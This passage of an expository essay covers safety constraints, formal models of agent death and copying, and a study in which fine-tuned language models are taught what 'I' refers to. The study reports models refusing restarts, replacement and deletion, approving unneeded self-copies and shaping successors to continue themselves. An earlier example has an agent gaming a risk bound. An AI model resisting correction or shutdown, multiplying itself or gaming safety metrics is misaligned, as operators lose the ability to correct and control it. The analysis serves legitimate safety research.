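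According to *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), a review of safety claims in control engineering, a hard safety constraint guarantees nothing unless the controller's optimisation problem always has a solution. If no policy satisfies the constraint, someone has to relax it, for example by raising the permitted risk from zero to 0.01 or by broadening the definition of "the agent". The change in definition is much harder to notice.

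Almost-sure guarantees for language models also depend on a definition. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove that their method produces safe responses almost surely, or in their words, "with a probability approaching one". The method tracks how much of a safety budget remains as the model writes, and in theory applies an infinite penalty once the budget runs out. The proof assumes a function that scores how unsafe each partial response is, and in the experiments other language models provide these scores.

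The measured safety rate was 100% on the model Beaver-7B-v3 and 91.04% on Alpaca-7B. The lower figure doesn't refute the theorem, because the working system only approximates the solution that the theorem describes. But if the cost function left out some kind of harm, the theorem would still be true, and responses that caused that harm would count as safe.

### Why a whole-run limit needs a memory

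The mathematics of whole-run limits also solves a problem that changing the definition can't remove. The best policy has to depend on whether the run has already failed, and the present state may not show this. If a tank's level is now within its limits, the reading is the same whether or not the tank overflowed an hour ago. For this reason, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets policies use information about the history.

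Schmid and colleagues solve the problem by adding one binary variable to the state. It starts at 1 and changes as follows:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t \cdot \mathbb{1}[X_{t+1} \notin F]$$

The indicator is 1 if the new state is outside the fatal set F and 0 otherwise. One failure sets b to 0 for the rest of the run, so the expected value of b at the end is the probability that the run never failed. The present state now includes all the information about past failures that the controller needs, so standard methods that work backwards from the last step can find the best policy.

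A simpler method, which needs no memory, penalizes every step spent in failure. Schmid's group compare two policies for a three-step run. The first has a 0.1 chance of failing at the first step and staying in failure, and the second has a 0.2 chance of failing at the last step. Their expected penalties are 0.3 and 0.2 times the penalty per step. If the policies are otherwise equal, the simpler method therefore selects the second, which is twice as likely to fail, however large the company makes the penalty per step.

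Because termination lasts, it makes the distortion worse. In a ten-period run, a 0.02 chance of termination in the first period would incur a larger expected penalty than a 0.15 chance in the last.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, extend the idea to runs with no end date. They add a second variable that equals 1 only at the moment of the first failure. A run can have only one first failure, so the probabilities for different times add up to the risk:

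$$P(X_t \in F \text{ for some } t) = \sum_{t} P(\text{first failure at time } t)$$

For the company's original process, the terms are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which sum to 1. A policy meets a bound of 0.05 only if its terms sum to 0.05 or less. Cordiano's group show that a policy can do this even when random disturbances have no maximum size, for example if they weaken over time.

### When failing pays

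The best policies under a whole-run limit can look objectionable. In a fishery example from the 2023 work by Schmid and colleagues, the goal is to catch as much fish as possible in 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units throughout with probability at least 0.75. Below that level the fish almost never recover. When the stock is in serious danger, the optimal policy is to try to catch whatever is left, because the run will probably break the limit anyway.

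The simpler method, which uses repeated penalties, isn't much better. It protects the stock until near the end, then crashes it to increase the catch. Its catch is 121.69 units, against 130.13 for the optimal policy, and both preserve the stock with probability 0.75. Both methods are mathematically sound, but the designer asked for the largest average catch and permitted failure in a quarter of runs.

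Schmid and his co-authors call such policies potentially "controversial". They think the formula suits tasks that restart many times and in which the constraint no longer matters after a failure. Their follow-up, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024), describes the behaviour as "hedonistic" and suggests that different definitions of safety might help.

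An agent that has made copies can exploit the same opening. Three restored copies have a risk of about 0.010, which leaves most of the company's 0.05 unused. Suppose that the agent's only other aim is to save electricity. It can then switch off every process at the start of a randomly chosen 4% of runs, and the total risk is

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.96 \approx 0.05$$

The agent has used copies to make accidental termination rare, and then used the rest of what the limit allows for deliberate termination. The almost-sure constraint would forbid this, but it would also forbid the three copies.

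Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, isolate the incentive in a problem with three states and one decision. From the starting state, one action is free but always leads to an unsafe state. The other adds 1 to the cost that the controller minimizes, and leads to a safe state half the time. The designer requires safety with probability at least 0.25. Always taking the second action would be safe half the time, at a cost of 1. The permitted policy with the lowest average cost is to toss a fair coin, taking the free action and certain failure on heads, and the second action on tails. It is safe a quarter of the time, as required, and its average cost is 0.5.

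They find the same pattern in a simulated delivery robot, which has to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using as little energy as possible. Under the standard formula, the robot sometimes gives up near the start, which uses almost no energy, and takes a long, safe route on the other runs. Raising the required probability mainly makes it give up on fewer runs.

Their repair is to stop counting the cost of unsafe runs, much as an airline wouldn't treat the fuel saved by a crash as a benefit. If C(h) is the cost of a run h, the new problem is

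$$\min_{\pi,\,a} E[a(h)\,C(h)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[a(h)\,\mathbb{1}[h \text{ is safe}]] \ge \alpha$$

Here α is the required probability of safety, and a(h) is a weight between 0 and 1 that the optimiser chooses together with the policy. Unsafe runs get a weight of zero, so failing no longer lowers the total.

Giving every safe run a weight of 1 would create the opposite problem, because the controller could remove a high-cost run from the total by making it fail. The repair therefore also allows high-cost safe runs a weight of zero, so that they count towards neither the cost nor the required probability. To apply these weights, the controller has to track both the cost so far and whether the run has failed.

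In the problem with one decision, tossing the coin and always paying are now tied, each with a counted cost of 0.25. The coin-tosser pays 1 on the quarter of runs that end safely. A controller that always pays ends safely on half its runs and can give each of those a weight of one half. The repair removes the reward for failing but doesn't make failure worse than success, so a second optimisation picks the safest of the tied policies, which is to pay every time.

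The effect on the robot was larger. In an environment with a narrow slit through an obstacle, the average cost of its failed runs rose from 0.68 under the standard formula to 6.75 after the repair, because the robot now failed while trying to get through the slit. The average cost of successful runs fell from 16.23 to 14.31, but the average over all runs rose from 9.46 to 11.39, so a company that also had to pay for failed runs would pay more.

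The repair improves the formula and would stop the company's agent from gaining by switching everything off. But it takes the safe set as given, just as the standard formula does. If the designer of the one-decision problem relabels the unsafe state as safe, the free action always succeeds, and the standard and repaired controllers both choose it every time. The company would do something similar if it decided that the agent survives whenever any copy is running. The agent could then save electricity by switching off the original process, and the repaired method would count the run as safe.

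## Formal results: the same choice under different definitions of the agent

The definition of "the agent" can determine what the agent does, as well as whether a policy passes the company's test. An agent that maximises its future reward has to predict which future observations will be its own. If the environment can copy, move or delete the agent, there are several possible answers. For some idealised agents, researchers have proved what follows from each one.

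### AIXI and AIMU

The best-known idealised agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No real computer could run it. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. AIXI starts by considering every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with short programs. As observations arrive, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them best, and it always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIMU is the same agent except that it knows the true environment from the start. Both agents multiply a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

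### Two accounts of an agent's death

In the standard version of this theory, nothing in the environment can touch the agent's program. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, removed that protection. Their environment can read and rewrite the agent's code at every step, and an infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever code it finds there. They define a "survival agent", which scores a point for each step at which its code matches the original:

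$$u_t = \mathbb{1}[c_t = c_0]$$

Here c_t is the code at step t and c_0 is the original code. The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and tries to score as many points as it can.

One of their examples resembles a restart from a backup. If the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and restores it on the next. The survival agent loses a point and then goes on scoring, much as Altman's sum of ones resumes after an outage. It would therefore accept maintenance if the alternative were bad enough. Over ten periods, for example, a restart that took one period would leave it with nine points, while a 20% chance of permanent deletion at the outset would leave it with eight on average. Without a worse alternative, it avoids the interruption. Once it assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never takes the action again, so it would not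 find out if the action had become harmless.

Ring and Orseau also argue that an ordinary reward-seeking agent can turn into a survival agent. If the agent controls a device that overwrites its observations, including the reward, before they reach it, it will set the reward to the maximum and leave it there. From then on, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. If the only possible replacement program earns nothing, the agent's best policy is the same as the survival agent's, although nobody gave it a survival constraint.

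Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a different way to represent death, in a gap in AIXI's arithmetic. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations at some point, and no general procedure can identify them all and remove them. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to all the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than one. Martin's group interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die:

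$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here h is the history so far, a is the action the agent has just taken, e stands for each possible next observation, and ν is the model of the environment. Death means the agent receives no more observations and so takes no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a state in which it received zero reward forever.

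Because that zero is fixed, whether the agent avoids or seeks death depends on the range of the other rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, AIMU avoids certain death whenever another action has any value. If the designer subtracts a constant so that every reward is negative, AIMU seeks death as soon as it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the best policy. Martin's group tentatively suggest that designers might use negative rewards to build an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to do so.

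The two accounts give different verdicts on a backup.

| Event | Ring and Orseau | Martin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The process stops, and an exact backup replaces it one step later | The agent loses one step | No death, if the observations then continue |
| The process stops, and nobody ever runs the backup | The agent scores nothing from then on | Death |
| An engineer corrects one line of the code | The agent scores nothing until someone reverses the correction | No death |

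The first row in the right-hand column treats an outage as a long wait for the next observation. Neither account covers a copy that runs on another machine after the original has stopped, because both describe one agent with one stream of observations.

It is also disputed whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it could just as naturally represent ignorance, because a program that stops making predictions may be a poor model of a world that carries on. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

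The choice of interpretation can reverse the agent's decision. In an example from their paper, one action pays 1 and is safe, while the other pays 2 but leaves half the probability missing each time the agent takes it. A reward at step t counts for (1/2)^t. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking the other action is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

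so the agent plays safe. If missing probability means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter consider a pessimistic rule that fills the gap with the worst rewards the agent could still receive. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so the agent counts on at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 for as long as the observations continue. The second action is then worth 1 + 1/3, or 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

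### Orseau's slots

An agent that can be in two places needs a richer model. Orseau (2014) provides one in *The Multi-Slot Framework*, motivated partly by Parfit's teleporter. The full definitions and proofs are in two papers by Orseau in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2014 conference proceedings edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider.

A slot is a place where an agent can run, such as a computer or a robot body. Slots are numbered, and each is empty or holds one agent. At every step, each agent chooses an action, and the environment then determines which slots, if any, will hold a copy of that agent next. An agent stays put if it is copied only to its own slot, moves if it is copied only to one other slot, and is deleted if it is not copied. It can also be copied to several slots at once. Each agent receives its observation after the copying, so two copies made in the same step can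 immediately get different rewards.

The agents can't see their slot numbers or find out directly that the environment has copied them. The environment can't read what is in the slots. Orseau's papers focus on environments in which an agent's fate depends only on its own history and the slot numbers, so no agent affects another.

AIMU's instruction to maximise its future reward is ambiguous in this setting because it doesn't specify whose observations count. Orseau lists many possible answers, some deliberately odd. The agent could count only what happens in slot 1, in its present slot or to the first of its copies, or it could count what happens to all its copies. It could count every agent with the same memories, or every agent that has ever performed a particular sequence of actions. At step t, it could count only the slot whose number is the t-th prime.

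The copy-centred agent counts all of its copies equally. If the outcome doesn't depend on chance and the agent knows which slot it is in, the value of taking action a after history h is

$$V_{\text{copy}}(h,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[r_j + \gamma V_{\text{copy}}(h_j)\right]$$

Here n is the number of copies after the action, r_j is the reward that copy j receives, h_j is that copy's history, and V_copy(h_j) is the value of carrying on from there. If there are no copies, the value is zero. Orseau divides by n because the sum could otherwise be infinite. If the copies doubled at every step and γ were 0.9, their combined weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step. Other weights would also solve this problem, and Orseau calls the choice of equal weights arbitrary. In the slides, Orseau interprets the formula in two ways. The agent may care equally about all its copies, or it may expect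 to become one of them without knowing which.

The slot-centred agent counts only what happens in one slot, i:

$$V_{\text{slot}}(h,a) = \begin{cases} r_i + \gamma V_{\text{slot}}(h_i) & \text{if slot } i \text{ still holds the agent} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the static version, the designer fixes the slot in advance. Orseau compares the slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to maximise while ignoring every other account. In the dynamic version, the agent cares about whichever slot it currently occupies and has to use its history to estimate which slot that is.

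The formulas have the same structure and the agents have the same knowledge and abilities, so any difference in the agents' behaviour comes from the definition of whose future counts.

### Moving by cut and paste

In the first experiment, the agent can stay in its slot for a reward of R′ or let the environment move it to the next slot for a reward of R. Only one instance exists at any time. In the running example, the move is like stopping the company's process, transferring its program and memory to a second server, and starting it there.

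The copy-centred AIMU compares

$$R' + \gamma V \quad \text{with} \quad R + \gamma V$$

where V is the value of the future, which is the same in either slot. It moves whenever R is greater than R′, even by a tiny amount.

The slot-centred AIMU assigns a value of at least R′ to staying and zero to moving, because its old slot will be empty if it moves. It therefore never moves if staying yields any reward. Offering a million times the usual reward for moving doesn't change this, because the AIMU counts the recipient as another agent.

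### Copying first and deleting later

The second experiment changes the order of events. If the agent accepts the offer, the environment copies it to a new slot and leaves it in the old one. The copy in the new slot receives R. The one in the old slot receives nothing, and the environment deletes it at the next step. This leaves one agent, in the new slot, as if the environment had moved it.

The slot-centred AIMU refuses again, because its slot would pay zero once and then be empty.

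The copy-centred AIMU may also accept, but only for a much larger reward. If R′ is 1 and γ is 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent accepts once and then stays put, the surviving copy gets R followed by a future worth 9, while the other gets nothing. The average of the two is (R + 9)/2, so the offer is worth taking only if R is more than 11.

An agent that accepts at every opportunity has the same threshold. Its value V satisfies

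$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + \gamma V) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}$$

Always staying is worth R′/(1 − γ), so the agent accepts if and only if

$$R > R' \cdot \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor γ | Reward needed for cut and paste | Reward needed for copying with delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than R′ | More than 3R′ |
| 0.9 | More than R′ | More than 11R′ |
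| 0.99 | More than R′ | More than 101R′ |

A more patient agent is more reluctant to be copied. Each copying gives half the weight to an instance with no future, so an agent that values the future more loses more.

The high price comes from the equal weights. If the copy with a future had a weight of w and the doomed one had the rest, the same calculation would give

$$R > R' \cdot \frac{1/w - \gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

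With γ at 0.9, the required reward is more than 11R′ at a weight of one half, about 2.1R′ at a weight of 0.9, and R′ at a weight of 1, as in cut and paste. An agent that ignored copies with only one step to live would treat the two experiments alike.

This also shows that Orseau's copy-centred agent doesn't follow the rule that any surviving copy is enough. Under that rule, delayed deletion carries no risk, because a copy is always running. But if the copy-centred agent expects to become one of its two copies at random, each move with delayed deletion gives it a one-half chance of ending, ten times the company's whole bound of 0.05. If the company moved its agent this way in each of ten periods, the agent would put its chance of surviving at 1 in 1,024, although a healthy copy with a complete memory of the experiment would be running at the end. If the company instead stopped the process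 before each transfer, the same agent would put its risk from the moves at zero.

Leuenberger, who worked on teleportation independently of Orseau, proposes a graded test of whether it is acceptable. The test uses a ratio to compare an agent's mind-states before and after teleportation with the mind-states, two days apart, of an agent that has not teleported. Teleportation can be an acceptable way to travel if the ratio is close to one, but is equivalent to suicide if the ratio is close to zero.

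### The agent that never expects deletion

AIMU is given the true environment, including the copy that will be deleted. AIXI has to learn about the environment from experience, and this experiment never gives it the relevant experience. Orseau's proof shows that, after a suitable history, AIXI accepts delayed deletion whenever R exceeds R′, however slightly, treating the offer exactly like cut and paste.

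The reason is a selection effect. Suppose AIXI has accepted the offer twenty times. The environment has deleted twenty instances, or will have after one more step. The surviving instance remembers twenty rewards and no deletions, so it expects another reward. Each deleted instance received a zero but had no chance to use that information.

Orseau illustrates this with a thought experiment. You are offered $100,000 to sleep in a grey room, where a machine will duplicate you during the night. One copy will wake in a blue room and receive the money, and the other will be painlessly killed in a red room. Most people would probably hesitate. But suppose you had already been forced to do this a thousand times without payment, and had woken in the blue room every morning. Would you now accept the offer? Your memories make the procedure seem safe, but you would have the same memories if a thousand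 people like you had died.

Orseau also gives AIXI the slot-centred definition, and in this version the agent's identity depends on habit. The agent knows that it is in some environment with delayed deletion, but it doesn't know which slots the copies go to, and its observations never reveal its own slot. In some of the possible environments, the surviving copy stays in the original slot and the copy that will be deleted goes to another. Accepting and refusing bring equal rewards.

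Suppose an operator forces this agent to accept the offer many times. When the agent calculates values, it counts only environments in which it has always occupied its own slot. After many forced acceptances, nearly all the weight in that calculation belongs to environments in which accepting keeps the agent in its slot. The agent has no comparable evidence that refusing would keep it there, so it goes on accepting when the operator gives back control. If the operator had forced it to refuse every time, it would go on refusing. The theorem holds for any fixed policy that a computer could follow, provided the operator enforces the policy for long enough.

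The agent cannot learn where it is from any observation. It assumes that it has always been in its own slot and treats whatever it has done so far as the way to stay there. If practical systems behaved similarly, an agent that a company moved every week might be willing to move again, while an agent with the same definition of itself that had never moved might resist.

### Surviving as evidence of safety

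A selection effect can mislead an agent even if nobody copies it. Martin and colleagues compare AIXI's belief in a risky environment with its belief in a safe one that is identical except that death never occurs. Each time the agent survives a step on which it could have died, its belief in the safe environment increases relative to its belief in the risky one. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that.

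In the running example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its server is the risky kind, with a 0.1 chance of stopping the process in each period, or a safe kind that never stops it. After n periods of survival, the probability that the server is risky is

$$\frac{0.9^n}{1 + 0.9^n}$$

Suppose the server really is risky, so that the chance of a stop in the next ten periods is always 0.65.

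| Periods survived | Agent's probability that the server is risky | Agent's estimate of its risk over the next ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.07 | 0.048 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

After 24 periods, the agent would report that it meets the company's bound of 0.05, when its true risk is thirteen times as high.

The agent's reasoning is reasonable, since a process on a risky server has only about an 8% chance of lasting 24 periods, which makes survival evidence of a safe server. But if the server is risky, every process that lasts that long gives the company too low a figure, and the processes that could have corrected it are gone.

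Copying makes such overconfident survivors easier to find. Of a thousand processes on independent risky servers, about 80 would still be running after 24 periods, each with no record of having stopped. Losses are even harder to notice when stopped copies are replaced. If three copies run and the survivors restart any that stop, about seven processes will stop in 24 periods on average. But each copy running at the end inherited its memories only from copies that survived, so it remembers no stops unless it keeps track of the others.

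Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero as long as it keeps surviving, whatever the true chance is. If AIXI checked a per-step limit against its own estimates, it would therefore eventually satisfy any limit above zero. No policy would satisfy a limit of exactly zero, because the estimate never reaches zero. AIXI always gives a little weight to programs that match its whole history and then stop.

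The theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. If one action is safe and another leads over a cliff, AIXI may avoid the cliff forever and go on believing that it is deadly. An agent becomes sure that risky actions were safe only if it takes them and survives.

Other evidence could also correct the estimate. Martin's two environments differ only in the chance of death, so AIXI can tell them apart only by its own survival. The company's agent, however, might be able to read the server's maintenance log or notice that neighbouring machines keep failing. A company that wants an accurate figure should still calculate it from records of all the processes it has started, including those that stopped, rather than from the estimate of one still running.

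### What the proofs leave out

AIXI and its relatives have unlimited computing power, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. The selection effect will probably also appear in real agents, because it requires only that an agent learn from its own record. The exact thresholds in Orseau's experiments are less likely to apply, since few real systems calculate the discounted value of every possible future.

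AIXI also stands outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, where nothing on the screen can overwrite the player's mind. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau points out that such an agent can still predict that it may be "killed" in some sense, such as by losing its sensors and limbs when an anvil falls on its body. But it can't foresee damage to its own reasoning, such as its process being stopped or its program being altered.

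Orseau's theorems assume that copies never interact, so they don't cover copies that restart each other, compete for electricity or compare results. This excludes the company's replacement scheme, in which three copies were enough to meet the bound. Orseau left interaction out because the theory had no good account of how several agents as powerful as AIXI could predict each other. In their survey of attempts to place AIXI inside its world, Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, which lets an agent reason about others like itself but still needs unlimited computation.

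The designer also chooses the definition of the agent. Orseau proposes rational choice as a test of identity: if an agent turns down a highly rewarded action, the consequences must in some way fail to preserve the agent. This test might reveal something about a person, whose views on identity nobody wrote down, but the slot-centred AIMU's refusal to move shows only that its designer defined it to count one slot. The habit result is a partial exception, because two agents with the same definition can come to behave in opposite ways.

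In 2012, two years before the work on slots, Orseau and Ring tried to avoid a fixed boundary by treating the agent as a block of computer memory inside the world and asking which initial contents would lead to the best future. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Orseau accepts that it is hard to work with but says the difficulty comes from the real world. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau asks, if an AI can duplicate itself and spread over many machines, "how can we really identify this agent as a single systemic entity?"

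## What happens when language models are taught what "I" refers to

Orseau's agents act on their definitions because the designer writes each definition into the formula the agent maximises. A language model has no such formula and learns what "I" refers to from text, so it might repeat a definition perfectly but ignore it when an operator proposes to shut it down. In October 2026, Hao and Ho tested whether this happens by teaching language models different definitions of "I" and then asking them to approve or refuse changes to themselves.

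### Definitions without wishes

The five models, all with published weights, were gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions, 25 on each of four subjects: what "I" refers to, what else would count as the same individual, which changes that individual survives, and when it ends. Eleven paraphrases of each question brought the total to 1,200. A Claude model answered every question once for each of five meanings of "I": the model's weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal and its preferences.

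Another Claude model checked that none of the resulting 6,000 dialogues contained a wish, an intention, a value judgment or a claim about consciousness. A model trained on the weights dialogues, for example, could learn that it ends when its parameters no longer exist anywhere, but not that this would be bad. The training therefore supplied an identity criterion, and with it a fatal set, but no bound and no reason to stay out of that set.

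Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, taught each definition to a separate version of each model. This gave 25 trained models to compare with the five originals.

### Which changes the models refused

In the first test, the model runs a service that checks records. An operator proposes a change, explains that the team's requirements will be met either way, and leaves the decision to the model. One proposal replaces the model's parameters and deletes every copy of the old ones. Another restarts its process. A third retires its model series, deleting all the other saved versions and planned successors. The last two give it a new goal or new preferences. Each model considered each proposal 64 times. Averaging the results of the five models gives these rates of refusal, in percent:

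| "I" refers to | New parameters | Restart | Series retired | New goal | New preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 53 | 29 | 39 | 69 | 97 |
| Weights | 71 | 11 | 52 | 52 | 74 |
| Instance | 59 | 62 | 72 | 85 | 90 |
| Family | 5 | 3 | 82 | 33 | 41 |
| Goal | 11 | 4 | 38 | 69 | 64 |
| Preferences | 23 | 9 | 71 | 76 | 91 |

For the first three proposals, models were most likely to refuse when their definition of "I" made the change fatal. The restart is the clearest example. Models that identified with their instance refused it 62% of the time, while those that identified with their family refused the same restart 3% of the time. Planned restarts are also the largest single danger to the original process in the running example, so an agent with the instance definition would probably be the hardest for the maintenance staff to work with.

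The size of the effect depends on which models the trained ones are compared with. Hao and Ho report that, compared with the untrained models, refusal of the matching change rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preferences. But averaging their own results for the individual models instead gives changes of +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6, in the same order. The reported figures are much closer to the gaps between each group of trained models and the other four groups, which are 47, 55, 24, 8 and 24.

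Fine-tuning of any kind can change how a model answers, and comparing trained models with one another removes that general effect. But a company that wants to know whether a definition will make its agent more resistant needs the comparison with the untrained model. In that comparison, the weights, instance and family definitions increased resistance to the matching change, and the goal and preference definitions didn't. The untrained models already refused new preferences 97% of the time, which left almost no room for an increase.

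The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Before training, gpt-oss declined to answer most questions about its own deployment, and it reached a decision on a new goal in only 9 of 64 attempts. Excluding gpt-oss, the goal definition raises refusal of a new goal by about 16 points. Gemma refused the restart every time before training, but only 22% of the time after learning that it was its running instance. The other four models refused much more often after the same training.

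In 14 of the 20 combinations where the proposal didn't match the definition, the trained models resisted less than the untrained models. The largest change in the table was one of these decreases, from 97% refusal of new preferences in untrained models to 41% in models that identified with their family. The family models also almost always agreed to have every copy of their parameters deleted, which untrained models refused about half the time. The instance definition was the exception, since it increased resistance to four of the five proposals. Models with this definition refused a new goal more often than models taught that they were their goal.

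A second test asked models to rank three of six packages to carry over to a new deployment while the existing one kept running. Models that identified with their weights put the parameters first 90% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained models. Models that identified with their family put the archive of earlier versions first only 2% of the time. When Hao and Ho reworded that option to cover the whole series, including planned successors, the figure rose to 63%, compared with 8% for untrained models. The low first result seems to come from the option's wording rather than a failure of the training. A model family continues whether or not anyone keeps its archive, and the models seem to have applied their definition carefully enough to make that distinction.

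### Replacement by a copy

Hao and Ho next described a second deployment, running separately, with the same parameters, memories, goal, preferences and tools. They asked the models whether it was "you", and whether it could take over their work while the operator shut them down and deleted their parameters. They repeated the second question with a replacement from a different model series that shared none of these things. In a separate scenario, the operator proposed making a full copy of the model, or of an unrelated system, for a place where another system was already doing the job. The figures are again percentages.

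| "I" refers to | Identical deployment is "me" | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement | Approves copy of itself | Approves copy of unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 | 0 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 | 19 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 | 16 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 | 25 |

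Models trained to identify with their weights behaved much as if any copy counted as their own survival. They approved their own deletion 74% of the time when an identical deployment would continue, and 18% of the time when the replacement was unrelated. Models trained to identify with a single instance usually refused, approving 11% and 5% of the time in the same two cases. This fits a definition of "I" under which they would not survive either replacement.

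The third column shows a risk in using the weights definition to make an agent relaxed about being shut down. Companies usually replace a model with a newer one that has different parameters, and the weights definition taught these models to refuse such replacements. Untrained models accepted the unrelated replacement 58% of the time, more than three times as often as models trained on the weights definition.

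Hao and Ho conclude that approval depends on whether the thing the model identifies with survives. The weights and instance results fit that conclusion well, but the results for the other definitions fit it less closely. A family doesn't end when an outsider replaces one of its members, yet family-trained models refused the unrelated replacement 72% of the time. Goal-trained models accepted the unrelated system about half the time, even though it had a different goal. Models' choices also didn't always match what they called "me". After family training, DeepSeek identified the identical deployment as itself in only 5% of its answers, but it let that deployment take over in 62%.

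### Copies that nobody needed

In the last scenario, another system was already doing all the work the copy would do. Untrained models approved the copy 15% of the time. Models trained on the four definitions that allow several selves at once approved it between 42% and 53% of the time, and those trained on the instance definition approved it 24% of the time. Nothing in the training dialogues suggested that more copies would be better.

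Training also made the models more willing to copy an unrelated system, which no untrained model approved, so part of this increase is not specific to copying themselves. The difference between the last two columns shows how much more a model favoured copying itself than the unrelated system. It was 15 points for the untrained models, 11 for the instance definition, and between 20 and 27 for the four plural definitions, so by this measure a plural definition had a modest effect.

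The overall effect is modest mostly because of Gemma, which approved a copy of itself 69% of the time before training, while the other four models never went above 3%. Training lowered Gemma's approval to 12% or less under every definition. Without Gemma, the preference for copying oneself rises from about 2 points to about 13 under the instance definition and to between 24 and 35 under the others. The effect is large in four models and reversed in Gemma, but with only 32 answers per model, it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures.

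Even the modest version matters for a survival constraint, because an agent with both the definition and the bound might make more copies than the bound requires. An agent in the running example has a reason to copy itself, since copies lower its computed risk. The models in this experiment had no such reason, but several still approved copies more often after learning that a copy would be them.

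### Building a successor

Hao and Ho then put the models in charge of their own successors. In the first of three scenarios, the model has built a more capable system in its own series. The operator will retire the model once the successor is running, but will keep a backup. The successor has no particular goal, preferences or idea of what it is. The model chooses whether to train it as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that follows the operator.

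Untrained models made the successor follow the operator 96% of the time and made it a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation 48%, 44% and 43% of the time. Models that identified with their weights or instance chose it only 11% and 10% of the time, probably because a freshly trained system can carry over neither the old parameters nor the old process. A few models chose to stay in charge after retirement, most often those that identified with their preferences (17%).

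Hao and Ho describe continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but their scenario contains no such instruction. The operator asks the model to develop the successor and lets the model choose the configuration. The result therefore shows a strong change in what the models preferred, but not disobedience. It is also odd that the goal and preference definitions had this effect, because under them a successor that has no goal or preferences yet isn't the same individual, whatever it learns to call itself. Hao and Ho accept that only the family definition makes this successor another self.

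In the second scenario, the model prepares training examples for its successor in six equal groups, each with a different definition of identity. It can leave the groups equal or raise one to half the total. The trained models raised the group that matched their own definition between 67% and 88% of the time, depending on the definition. Instance-trained models did this 69% of the time, even though no successor could be them.

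This might mean only that the models tended to pass on their beliefs about identity. The third scenario tested this. For example, the model is the last system with its goal, and no backup will exist. It can give the successor that goal or a different one, and it can also teach the successor to identify with whatever goal it has. A model that tended only to spread the belief would accept a successor with the same belief but a different goal. Models with the family, goal and preference definitions chose that kind of successor 2% or 3% of the time, and they kept what they identified with in at least 94% of their answers.

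Hao and Ho read this as evidence that the models were trying to continue themselves, but a simpler explanation is that models tend to leave existing settings alone. The untrained models had not learned to identify with their current preferences, yet they kept them in about 98% of answers. When Hao and Ho asked three of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated deployment, the goal-trained versions kept the unrelated system's goal 93% of the time, compared with 97% for their own. Most of the behaviour can therefore be explained without referring to a self, although the gap was wider for the family definition, at 80% against 93%.

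### From stated choices to a numerical bound

None of these models had to keep the probability of anything below 0.05. Each proposal had a certain outcome, so the models never had to weigh a small chance of ending against the value of the task. The refusal rates can't be read as risks, either. Suppose that an instance-trained agent ran the company's experiment and blocked 62% of planned restarts, as the models said they would, but had no influence over power cuts and hardware faults. The chance that its process stops in each period would fall from 0.1 to about 0.063, and the risk over ten periods would be

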